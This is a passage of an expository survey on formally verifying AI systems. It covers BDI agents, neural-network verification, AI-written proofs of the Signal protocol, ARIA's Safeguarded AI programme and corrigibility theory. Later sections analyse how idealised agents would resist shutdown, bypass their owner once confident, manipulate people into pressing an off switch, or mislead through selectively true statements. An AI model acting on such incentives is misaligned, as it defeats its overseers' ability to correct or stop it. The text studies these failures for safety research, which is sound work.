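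So the critics are right that nobody is close to proving that a powerful AI will never harm people. Their objection holds against Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for molecules that are "provably safe for humans", but not against the pair's simpler targets. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues is still useful for organising a conditional claim that the risk is below a stated limit if the world stays within a given model. The critics would call that an estimate, since they accept that proofs about approximate models are useful for cars and drones. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call such a result a "guarantee", which a reader who knows the condition does not need to settle.

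One of the critics' forecasts already looks too pessimistic. They saw little evidence that AI would soon help much with specification and modelling, and expected major help only with superintelligence. The improvement on Planetarium between 2024 and 2026 is a counterexample, though a modest one, since the possible actions in those problems are already modelled.

### Learning a world model that can be verified

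An agent in a changing environment must update its world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that a verifier can analyse, and keep checking those models as they learn. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a working system. Its running example is a robot that delivers packages in a busy warehouse.

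The robot starts with a specification such as "eventually deliver, and always avoid collisions". Software converts this formula into a reward, a score that the robot learns to maximise, so that it is trained on the same goal it is verified against. This is difficult because learning to satisfy formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) is intractable in general. Delgrange suggests more limited logics that give early events more weight than late ones, and some of these logics are known to be learnable.

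While it practises, the robot also builds a simplified model of the warehouse and estimates how far that model departs from what it observes. Suppose it has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a short cut. The model predicts that the short cut is safe, but only because the robot has rarely been there and has not met the forklifts that use it. Under Delgrange's proposal, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had gathered enough data. A related method keeps every world model that is consistent with the data so far, and accepts a change in the robot's behaviour only if it improves the outcome in all of them. This again applies the principle of overestimating possibilities, now to a model that is still being learned. So far such methods need a great deal of data and work mainly in small, simple environments.

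Delgrange proposes using a language model to handle surprises. If a corridor were blocked, for example, the language model would write a small program describing the new situation in a formal modelling language, and a model checker would test the program against the specification. If the model checker found a counterexample, the language model would use it to try again. The model checker's results could also be used to train the language model to write better descriptions over time.

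A model checker can determine whether such a description is consistent and whether a plan is safe within it, but not whether the description fits the warehouse. The gaps that *Specula* found in AI-written models of software are likely to be worse here, since a warehouse full of people is harder to describe than software. Only further observation can correct the description, and the robot has to act in the meantime.

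Delgrange also lets the language model revise the specification when the corridor is blocked. Changing "deliver by the main corridor" to "deliver by any corridor" is reasonable. But if the same process could relax "always avoid collisions", a robot that failed verification could pass by weakening the rule. The system's builders would have to keep the safety rules where the robot cannot edit them.

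## Proving that an agent's decisions meet the specification

One way to stop a robot from changing its safety rules is to put them in a small program that people write by hand, and to let that program make the important decisions. A verifier can then examine those decisions even if the rest of the system is too complicated or unpredictable to analyse. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) sets out this design, and researchers later used it to prove that an agent flying an unmanned aircraft would follow a ranking of ethical principles in an emergency.

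### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The design has three layers. The lowest is hardware, such as sensors and motors. Above it is a control layer, which makes continuous adjustments and may use neural networks. At the top, an agent makes the high-level choices. In an unmanned aircraft, for instance, the autopilot can fly to a destination by itself, and the agent steps in only to change the destination or deal with a fault. Engineers test the hardware in real conditions, study the control layer with mathematical analysis and simulation, and reserve formal verification for the agent.

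The agent is suited to verification because it rarely needs exact measurements, and its choices depend on a limited number of yes-or-no facts. For example, the control layer may track the fuel level continuously, while the agent's decisions depend only on whether the level has fallen below a threshold. Engineers could instead model the whole system as a hybrid automaton, which combines separate modes of operation with equations for continuous change. But verifying such models scales badly as the reasoning gets more complex, according to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013).

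Most agents of this kind have a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. Beliefs are the agent's stored information about itself and its surroundings, some of which may be false. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The terms come from human psychology but here refer to entries in a program's memory. A verifier can read these entries to check why the agent did something as well as what it did.

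The programmer supplies plans, each of which lists steps toward a goal and the beliefs the agent must have before it starts. In an example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, if the agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, processes any messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out the next step.

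### Checking every run of the program

Suppose somebody wants to prove that this agent never buys food unless it believes it has money. With B for "the agent believes", the specification is:

G (buy_food → B has_money)

The model checker runs the program and lets the sensors report anything. In the first cycle they can report money or no money, and food or no food, so the checker follows four branches. The plan applies only in the branch where the agent believes it has money and no food, and there the agent sets off for the shop. The checker branches again in a later cycle, because the sensors might now report that the money is gone. Read literally, the plan tests for money only at the start, so after the agent reaches the shop, its next step is still to buy food. Taking that step without believing that it has money breaks the rule, and the checker returns the whole run as a counterexample.

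A programmer might easily have missed this, since the plan looks sensible and works unless a wallet is lost on the way. The programmer can fix the plan by making the agent test for money again in the same cycle as the purchase, then run the checker again. When a run reaches a state that the checker has already explored, with the same beliefs, intentions and remaining steps, the checker can stop following that run. If it covers every run without finding a violation, it has proved the property.

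Fisher, Dennis and Webster use a tool called Agent Java PathFinder, which executes the agent's own program on a modified virtual machine (the software that runs Java programs). Nobody has to write a separate model of the program and risk leaving out one of its behaviours, as AI systems often did in the *Specula* tests. The world model is also very simple. It lets the sensors report anything at any time, so it overestimates what could happen, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. This increases computing time, since each extra yes-or-no report can double the number of branches in every cycle.

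### An aircraft that ranks its options

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) adds an ethical policy to a BDI agent. The resulting system, Ethan, assumes that decisions in normal circumstances are ethical because testing or verification has already covered them. In an emergency the agent may need a plan that nobody prepared, so it gets candidate plans from a separate planning program. Because planning programs are hard to verify, the design leaves this one unverified and requires it to label each candidate with the principles the plan would violate (*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018). In the aircraft study, the labels recorded what the aircraft might collide with and which rules of the air it would break.

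The agent then compares the labels. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) restates the definition of an ethical policy as a finite set of principles with a total order, so any two principles are ranked against each other, though they may tie. The agent favours plans with the fewest and least serious violations. One candidate plan in the study was to land in a field with overhead power lines, which risked damaging critical infrastructure.

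Suppose the policy ranks danger to people as the gravest violation, damage to infrastructure second and a breach of the rules of the air third. The engine fails, and the planner offers a busy road, the field with the power lines, and an empty field on the far side of restricted airspace. The agent should choose the empty field or, if that is out of gliding range, the field with the power lines. In other cases, one plan may violate a single grave principle while another violates three minor ones, so the programmer has to decide whether the agent compares the number of violations or their gravity first.

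The model checker proved that the agent chose a plan that violated a principle only when all the other available plans were worse. This kind of property is useful in emergencies because absolute rules, such as "never damage infrastructure", give no guidance when every option breaks one. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) cites the work as an advance on systems that only classify choices as ethical or unethical.

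The check has to cover every set of labelled plans the planner might return. With three principles, each plan can have any of eight sets of labels, including the empty set, so three plans give 512 combinations. Four principles and six plans give nearly 17 million. Each combination also branches as the agent's beliefs change. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that verifying four properties of an unmanned aircraft took four days. Four days is acceptable for an aircraft program that seldom changes, but would be a nuisance for developers who release a new version every week.

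### What the proof leaves out

Dennis and colleagues proved that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Both "available" and "beliefs" limit the result considerably. If the planner overlooks an empty field and offers only the road and the power lines, the agent will choose the power lines and the proof will still hold. If the planner labels the road as empty when it is full of cars, the agent will land there. The proof also takes the ranking as given, so it would be equally valid for a policy that treated damage to the aircraft as worse than danger to people.

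Errors in perception are probably the most serious omission, because they can affect every decision. Suppose a delivery robot provably never drives at anything it believes to be a person, but its camera fails to recognise one person in a thousand. If the robots in a city meet ten thousand people a day, they will fail to recognise about ten, and the theorem does not guarantee that they won't drive at those ten.

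Fisher, Dennis and Webster verify the agent's choices instead of the outcomes because nobody can model the real world precisely enough to be certain what an action will do. They compare the agent to a person, whom others generally regard as behaving safely if they considered all the information they had and competently chose what seemed the safest option. On this view, the crucial thing to prove is that the agent never deliberately does something it believes to be unsafe. If an accident happens anyway, investigators can tell whether the agent's information was wrong or it knew of the danger and went ahead.

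The distinction is useful after an accident, but the comparison with people is too generous to the agent. We also expect drivers to look where they are going, and we would have little sympathy for one who honestly believed the road was empty because he hadn't cleaned his windscreen. A robot likewise needs a test of its perception, equivalent to a driver's eyesight test.

After verifying the agent, engineers can add statements about its surroundings and derive a property of the larger system. For the delivery robot, the model checker might prove that "whenever the agent believes a person is ahead, it orders the brakes on". Engineers then assume that whenever a person is ahead the agent soon believes it, and that the brakes work when the agent orders them on. Together the three statements imply that the robot brakes for people. The first is a theorem, but the other two need evidence from tests,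 so the conclusion is only as reliable as the camera and the brakes. The derivation shows engineers what they have to test.

A related design replaces the planner's labels with a "consequence engine", which simulates the outcome of each possible action and selects the most ethical option. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) notes that Agent Java PathFinder can verify such systems too. The proof then assumes that the simulator is accurate, instead of assuming that the labels are correct.

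*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* recommends that symbolic BDI agents make all of a system's executive decisions, so that engineers can verify those decisions. In agents that take their plans from a language model, the component that is hardest to verify makes them instead.

### Why learned components are harder

Training sets a neural network's numerical weights, and nobody writes its plans. To determine what the network will do, a verifier has to reason about arithmetic with those weights. Wing mentions one technique for this, interval analysis, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range.

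Suppose a tiny network decides whether a car should brake. Its input x is a sensor reading of 5 with an error of up to 1 either way, so x lies between 4 and 6. The network has two hidden units, a = max(0, x − 3) and b = max(0, x − 2), and it brakes if b − a is greater than zero. Interval analysis computes a range of 1 to 3 for a and 2 to 4 for b. Because it treats these ranges as independent, it calculates the smallest possible b − a as 2 − 3 = −1 and cannot prove that the car will brake. In fact, b − a is 1 for every x between 4 and 6, because a and b rise together.

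The verifier can still succeed by cutting the input range into smaller pieces. If each piece is half a unit wide, b − a is at least 0.5 in every piece, and four short calculations prove that the car brakes for every one of the infinitely many possible readings. But an image has thousands of inputs, and cutting the ranges of just a hundred of them into four would produce about 10⁶⁰ pieces, far too many to examine.

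Better methods keep track of how the units depend on one another, but they have to deal with units that switch on and off. The unit a, for example, passes its value on when x is above 3 and outputs zero otherwise. Three hundred such units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, which is too many to check one by one, just as with three hundred yes-or-no inputs. Verifiers reduce the number by showing that most of the units cannot switch within the range of inputs being checked, which is why a small range is much easier to handle than a large one. Large language models are harder to verify because they have millions of hidden units, and because a harmless change to a sentence may be a large change in the numbers that represent it.

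Verifying a network also requires a description of its inputs. Wing replaces the relation E, M ⊨ P with D, M ⊨ P, where M is now the trained model and D describes the data it will receive. D may be a probability distribution or a random process that generates inputs. It has to cover unseen data as well as the data that developers already have, so verification requires assumptions about how the two are related. Wing lists further questions, including whether developers should respond to a failed property by repairing the model, changing the property or collecting new data.

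A small error in D can make the proven failure rate much too low. Suppose a verifier proves that a braking network fails on at most 0.1% of images drawn from D, but suppose the probability D gives to any set of images is only known to be within one percentage point of the truth. The real failure rate could then be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the proven bound, because all of the discrepancy might fall on images the network gets wrong. Developers who want to rely on the original bound would need D to be accurate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

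How hard a property is to prove depends partly on whether it concerns the trained network. Robustness does, and so do most formal measures of fairness, which also depend on the data distribution D because they compare averages over a population. Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any result can change when one person's record is added to or removed from the data. Developers can guarantee this by adding the right amount of random noise during training. The proof is about the training procedure, so it is easier and doesn't require understanding the resulting network.

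For a network that controls a machine over time, researchers can train a second function as a certificate. Ammann regards these certificates as a promising way to verify systems whose behaviour is too complicated for a proof by hand, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the British research programme of that name. A barrier function, for example, assigns a number to every state of a robot and its surroundings. The verifier checks that every starting state has a number of zero or less, that every collision has a number above zero, and that no single step the network might choose leads from a state at or below zero to one above it. If all three checks pass, the robot never collides in the model, however long it runs. Finding such a function may take a lot of computing. The third check also has to cover the network's response to every state at or below zero, so it runs into the difficulties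 of interval analysis again.

Wing also calls for ways to combine proofs about parts into a proof about the whole. For the delivery robot, a guarantee about its camera network and a theorem about its agent are each of limited use alone, and they can be combined only if "the agent believes a person is ahead" means the same thing in both.

### What proofs used to cost

Until recently, people wrote most large proofs about software themselves, with help from tools. The standard example is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, seL4 took twenty years to prove, and CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took six. The seL4 figure must be the combined labour of a team, since the team published the first proof in 2009 after a few years' work. The kernel is small, and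 very few organisations could spend twenty person-years on each small program they use.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether expensive verification improves security in practice. Its HACMS programme put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles and had teams of attackers try to break in. Ammann reports that the components withstood sustained attack, even in a manned helicopter, but that the effort of proof had always scaled poorly with the size of a system. HACMS is good evidence that verified software resists skilled attackers in practice, though it covered a limited number of systems. The theorems were about the software components and would have held regardless of who or what decided where the helicopter went.

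### Proofs written by AI

In 2026 AI agents began to write such proofs in large quantities. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Anthropic's Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that would misuse memory. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops the Lean proof language, reports that the result was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new strategies. The estimate implies that the work went four or five times faster, but nobody did the same work without AI to check it.

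Other teams automated more of the work. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean and gave the resulting theorems to two commercial AI provers. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, had agents write proofs without human help for 16,700 lines of Rust that implement encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The proofs show that the code uses memory safely, never halts with an error and computes what the standards require. The whole development takes 237,000 lines of Lean, about 14 for each line of Rust. Agents also helped translate the published standards into Lean, but experts had to design and review the translation.

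The largest example is the verification of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified the protocol's core protections "down to machine instructions" (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of the same name that did this. Human researchers and AI models first wrote the security goals as specifications in Lean, and human experts reviewed every one. The team also needed a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of the processors in most phones. Prover agents then wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it proved the approved specification.

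The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. Roughly 1.2 million concern the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million show that the machine code carries it out correctly. Verifying the machine code directly was laborious, but it means nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

One of the properties is forward secrecy: somebody who steals a phone's keys today cannot read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security: a conversation becomes private again after an attacker loses access. Like Rabin's proof, the proofs of most of the properties assume that certain building blocks are hard to break with an ordinary computer. A separate proof deals with attacks by a future quantum computer, but it covers only the secrecy of the initial handshake, where two phones agree on a key. It is a symbolic proof, which assumes that the encryption itself cannot be broken and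 covers only attacks that get around it.

As a check, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the code. In both cases the system proved that the faulty version violated a security property. This is better evidence than a failure to find a proof, which might only mean that the agents had stopped searching. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a report that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined.

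Those parts are narrower than some headlines implied. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a small command-line program, linked to Signal's code library, that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The proofs do not cover the rest of the library or key generation, and an app with predictable keys would be insecure however well it used them. They also do not cover Signal's phone app, which could decrypt a message correctly and still display it to the wrong person.

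DeepMind finished in four weeks what it described as years of work for expert teams. The comparison with seL4 is rough. The Signal Foundation had already verified some of the code, which helped, and DeepMind did not disclose the project's cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Running a large number of agents for four weeks may be expensive. But the scarce resource in the seL4 project was the time of a few specialists, and DeepMind's project clearly needed far less of it.

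The specialists are now needed mainly for reading. All 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, or about 500 book pages. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that agents also audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Proofs have become easier to produce, and this has already changed the plans of the largest public project in this field. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research. The programme began work in mid-2024 under its first director, David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It had three parts. One would build mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to physical systems such as energy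 grids and supply chains. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI proposes.

ARIA cancelled the second part. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed for its main phase, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not select none of the teams. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with him, ARIA's chief technology officer then suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and he saw little point in paying a dedicated team to develop abilities that commercial models would soon have anyway. Given the proofs produced in 2026, he seems to have been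 right, at least about the ability to write proofs.

ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning, nearly a third of the budget, to the tools. In a new thesis published in May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers having become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA also dropped a planned call for proposals on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, events had falsified the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available.

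The second reason changes the programme's purpose more than the first does. A gatekeeper protects the world from the AI behind it, but only if developers agree to use one. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration for power grids and air traffic control, protects its owner from any developer's AI, without needing that developer's agreement. It does not protect against a powerful AI that does harm in some other way. The turn away from physical systems also fits the critics' argument that proofs work much better for software than for the physical world, though ARIA did not give that as a reason. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve.

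The tools do more than prove theorems about code. They include a common language for models that mix software, physics and chance, in which a specification might limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Another tool is a database that many AI agents can use at once and that can reject changes that lack a proof. A third helps people write and audit specifications, because, as Ammann observes, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications as machines take over the proving. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them, an approach similar to that of HACMS. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

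### Verified software and verified AI

Gemini's proofs about Signal are no reason to trust Gemini with any other task, because nobody proved anything about Gemini itself. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software written by AI coding agents, likewise treats the agent as an unreliable producer of code and uses a prover to check whether the code meets its specification. For what the proofs miss, it uses weaker checks, including tests against other people's software and measurements of whether the program's running time leaks secrets.

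This arrangement works well when the product is code that people can check before using it. But an agent that negotiates a contract or treats a patient makes a stream of decisions, and there may be no specification to check them against and no time to look for a proof. Ammann assumes that AI can speed up formal methods without people having to trust it blindly, but concedes that the gain depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. For example, an agent that helps draft a specification could make it subtly too weak.

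The two kinds of verification can be combined in the aircraft. On the ground, a language model could write the plans for a BDI agent, and a model checker could verify them before take-off. The aircraft would then fly with the verified agent but without the language model. The agent's choices would be provably right by its own ranking and beliefs, but it could handle only the kinds of emergency that its plans covered. If the language model were also on board to handle other emergencies, its decisions would have no such proof.

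## Theorems about agents that are uncertain of their goals or have none

No model checker can examine every decision a language model might make while running, but someone could still try to prove that a certain kind of agent would have no reason to misbehave. Such a proof starts from an idealised agent, defined by its beliefs and what it tries to maximise, and derives what that agent would choose, without examining a program. It does not show whether any real system resembles the ideal one, whereas in guaranteed safe AI a verifier checks the system that people will use.

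### Russell's "provably beneficial" machines

Stuart Russell prefers to work on a machine's incentives because he doubts that restrictions would hold. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, compares provably enforceable limits on a superintelligent machine to tax law without loopholes, written for superintelligent tax evaders. He would take away the machine's reason to look for loopholes by building it on three principles:

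- Its only purpose is to realise human values, and it has no wish to protect itself.
- It starts out uncertain what those values are.
- It learns about them by observing the choices people make.

Such a machine has a utility function, as some definitions of Friendly AI require, but the function is the human's and the machine does not know it exactly. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should conclude that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

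The design also changes how the machine uses praise and blame. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise a reward signal, so it could do very well by seizing control of that signal, for instance by manipulating the person who supplies it. Russell's machine treats the signal as evidence about what the person values, so tampering with the signal would only destroy information.

"Provably beneficial" refers to a theorem that, in some simple cases, a person will do better on average with the robot than without it, whatever that person values. Russell calls the theorem's assumptions reasonable, if not strictly true.

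### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would let a human switch it off. In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

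Suppose a household robot might clear out the attic. It believes there is an 80% chance that its owner would welcome this, which would be worth +10, and a 20% chance that the attic contains letters the owner would hate to lose, which would make the action worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the owner knows about any letters and always decides correctly, waiting for the owner's decision has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The gain of 4 is the expected loss that the owner's veto prevents.

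The argument works for any beliefs the robot has. Let U be the value of the action to the human. Acting yields U, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields the larger of the two if the human decides correctly. Waiting is therefore at least as good, on average, as acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

This requires the human's decision to carry information. If lightning disabled the robot half the time, regardless of what was in the attic, leaving itself exposed would be worth only half of 4, and the robot would do better to protect itself and act.

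Human mistakes weaken the incentive too. If the owner decides wrongly with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. With an error rate of 10%, that is 6.8, still well above 4. Once e exceeds one third, the robot does best by bypassing its owner. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

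People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the human allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 10, the owner forbids a welcome clearance 27% of the time but allows a disastrous one only 12% of the time. Waiting is worth about 5.4, so the robot still waits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

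In this game, the robot loses no points by asking the owner a question. If a question took up time and patience worth more than four points to the owner, the robot would do better to act without asking, even if the owner never made mistakes. The same would often be true of an agent that takes thousands of small steps a day.

### When the machine stops deferring

The robot has an incentive to wait because it is unsure whether the owner would welcome the clearance, and this incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the owner would. In the table, only that confidence changes, and the values stay at +10 and −20.

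| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never better than acting |

Designers can't fix this by simply making the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

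MIRI's objection to Russell's programme, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason to study them, but once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information. If the robot could disable its switch, read the owner's diaries and then judge the attic with an error rate of 1%, doing so would be worth 7.88, compared with 6.8 for deferring to an owner who errs 10% of the time.

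Some defenders see nothing wrong with this, because an owner benefits when a robot that really knows best goes ahead. The danger is a robot that is confident but mistaken. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had made the same point with an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

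Russell's own account contains a partial reply. He says that the machine may never become completely certain about human values, and he accepts that people often act against their own values (the loser of a chess game did not mean to lose), so machines will need much better cognitive models of humans to learn from them. But a robot that is 99% confident is still uncertain, and it will not defer to an owner who errs one time in twenty. Better models of people would help, but needing them means that the theorem's value depends on how accurately the robot models its owner.

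In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls uncertainty about human objectives crucial to building beneficial machines of any level of intelligence. But a more intelligent machine would presumably learn faster, so the machines that people most need to be able to correct might be the first to lose this uncertainty.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

MIRI wanted a machine that would accept correction even if it thought the correction was a mistake. Soares and colleagues called such a machine corrigible. It would let its programmers alter it or turn it off, would not deceive or manipulate them, would repair its safety measures or at least report that they had broken, and would ensure that any systems it created behaved the same way.

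They began with a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, sees whether anybody has pressed the button, and acts again. Its programmers have written a utility function for its normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent will:

- shut down when somebody presses the button;
- not prevent anybody from pressing it;
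- not press it or get others to press it;
- build only agents that also obey the button;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious method is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the reward has to be the right size. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its normal work. If shutting down gives it 3, it will give up almost 7 points to keep people away from the button. If shutting down gives it 15, it will give up almost 5 to get somebody to press the button, and the easiest way might be to behave alarmingly. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the number of points the agent expects from its work changes.

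Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique called utility indifference, devised by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, which adjusts the payment automatically. If somebody presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

f(a) = E[normal utility | not pressed, a] − E[shutdown utility | pressed, a]

E stands for the expected value. The correction makes the two outcomes equally attractive on average, whatever the agent does first. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button and will not give up anything, however small, to change the chance of a press.

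But they also proved that the agent will not accept even the smallest loss to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery and could spend a minute making the machines obey the button. The correction compensates it for anything it would lose in a shutdown, so it has no reason to spend the minute.

In the other failure, the agent arranges for the button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose its normal goal is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given an unpressed button would be 10, and the correction would raise the value of a pressed button to 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because it then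 expects 10 instead of 5. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after every piece of bad luck, so that people would press the button.

Even the shutdown utility was hard to write, because an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it let go of the machinery at once. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was wide open. The off-switch game improves on indifference in one way, because its robot has an incentive to learn the human's decision. But the robot stops deferring when it considers the human too unreliable, a case that corrigibility was also supposed to cover.

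In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) added a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent and proved that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile" universes. Agents in these universes have an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. In a hostile universe, something strong enough might still break the layer.

### Ranking deference above usefulness

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores, in descending order of importance:

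1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message it sends is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing the prospects of a range of other goals, as irreversible actions tend to do.
5. Usefulness: the value of the task itself, which must lie within fixed bounds.

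The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with gaps between the weights large enough that usefulness cannot outweigh the safety scores. If deference has a weight of 200 and usefulness a weight of 1 in the attic example, then, counting only these two scores, waiting is worth 200 + 8 − 12e and acting is worth −200 + 4. The robot therefore waits even for an owner who is always wrong. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the agent always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimises its impact, and pursues its task only within those limits. The agent's deference does not depend on doubt, so within the model this answers the problem of fully updated deference.

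However, this makes the owner worse off. If the owner errs more than a third of the time, it would have been better for the robot to act, and if the owner errs more than two thirds of the time, it would be better to have no robot. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. The proof of benefit assumes that a vigilant human presses the switch whenever the evidence suggests that acting would be worse than stopping, and that shutting down at the start is not harmful on average.

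An agent can be truthful in this sense and still mislead people. A robot that reports dust and old newspapers in the attic is truthful even if it leaves out the letters. If its usefulness score is wrong, it has a motive to choose the true sentences most likely to win approval. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent with a penalty for deception would look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception did not cover. They compared such penalties to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread. Nayebi's weights prevent gains elsewhere from outweighing the penalty, but they do not close gaps in the definition.

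Another of Nayebi's theorems covers many rounds and allows for errors in the agent's learned scores and in its planning. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. Let γ be the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now, and let W be the sum of the weights, with the weight on usefulness multiplied by the largest usefulness possible. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ). The margin for low impact is smaller than the low-impact weight, while W is more than four times that weight, because three of the other weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below one ninth, so the theorem applies only to agents that give very little weight to future rewards.

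The bound also multiplies the errors by a factor that grows with each round. If γ is one tenth, the factor is 11 for two rounds and more than a billion for ten, because an agent that gives later rewards little weight can misbehave later while barely lowering its total score. The theorem therefore gives useful assurance only over a few rounds or with extremely small errors. The guarantee of benefit is even harder to obtain, because the theorem's definitions require the expected usefulness of the worst round to equal the most that any round can be worth.

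Nayebi stipulates that new agents inherit all five scores. An attacker could overwrite the scores, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever misbehave. The proof works because such a program could also tell whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

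### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

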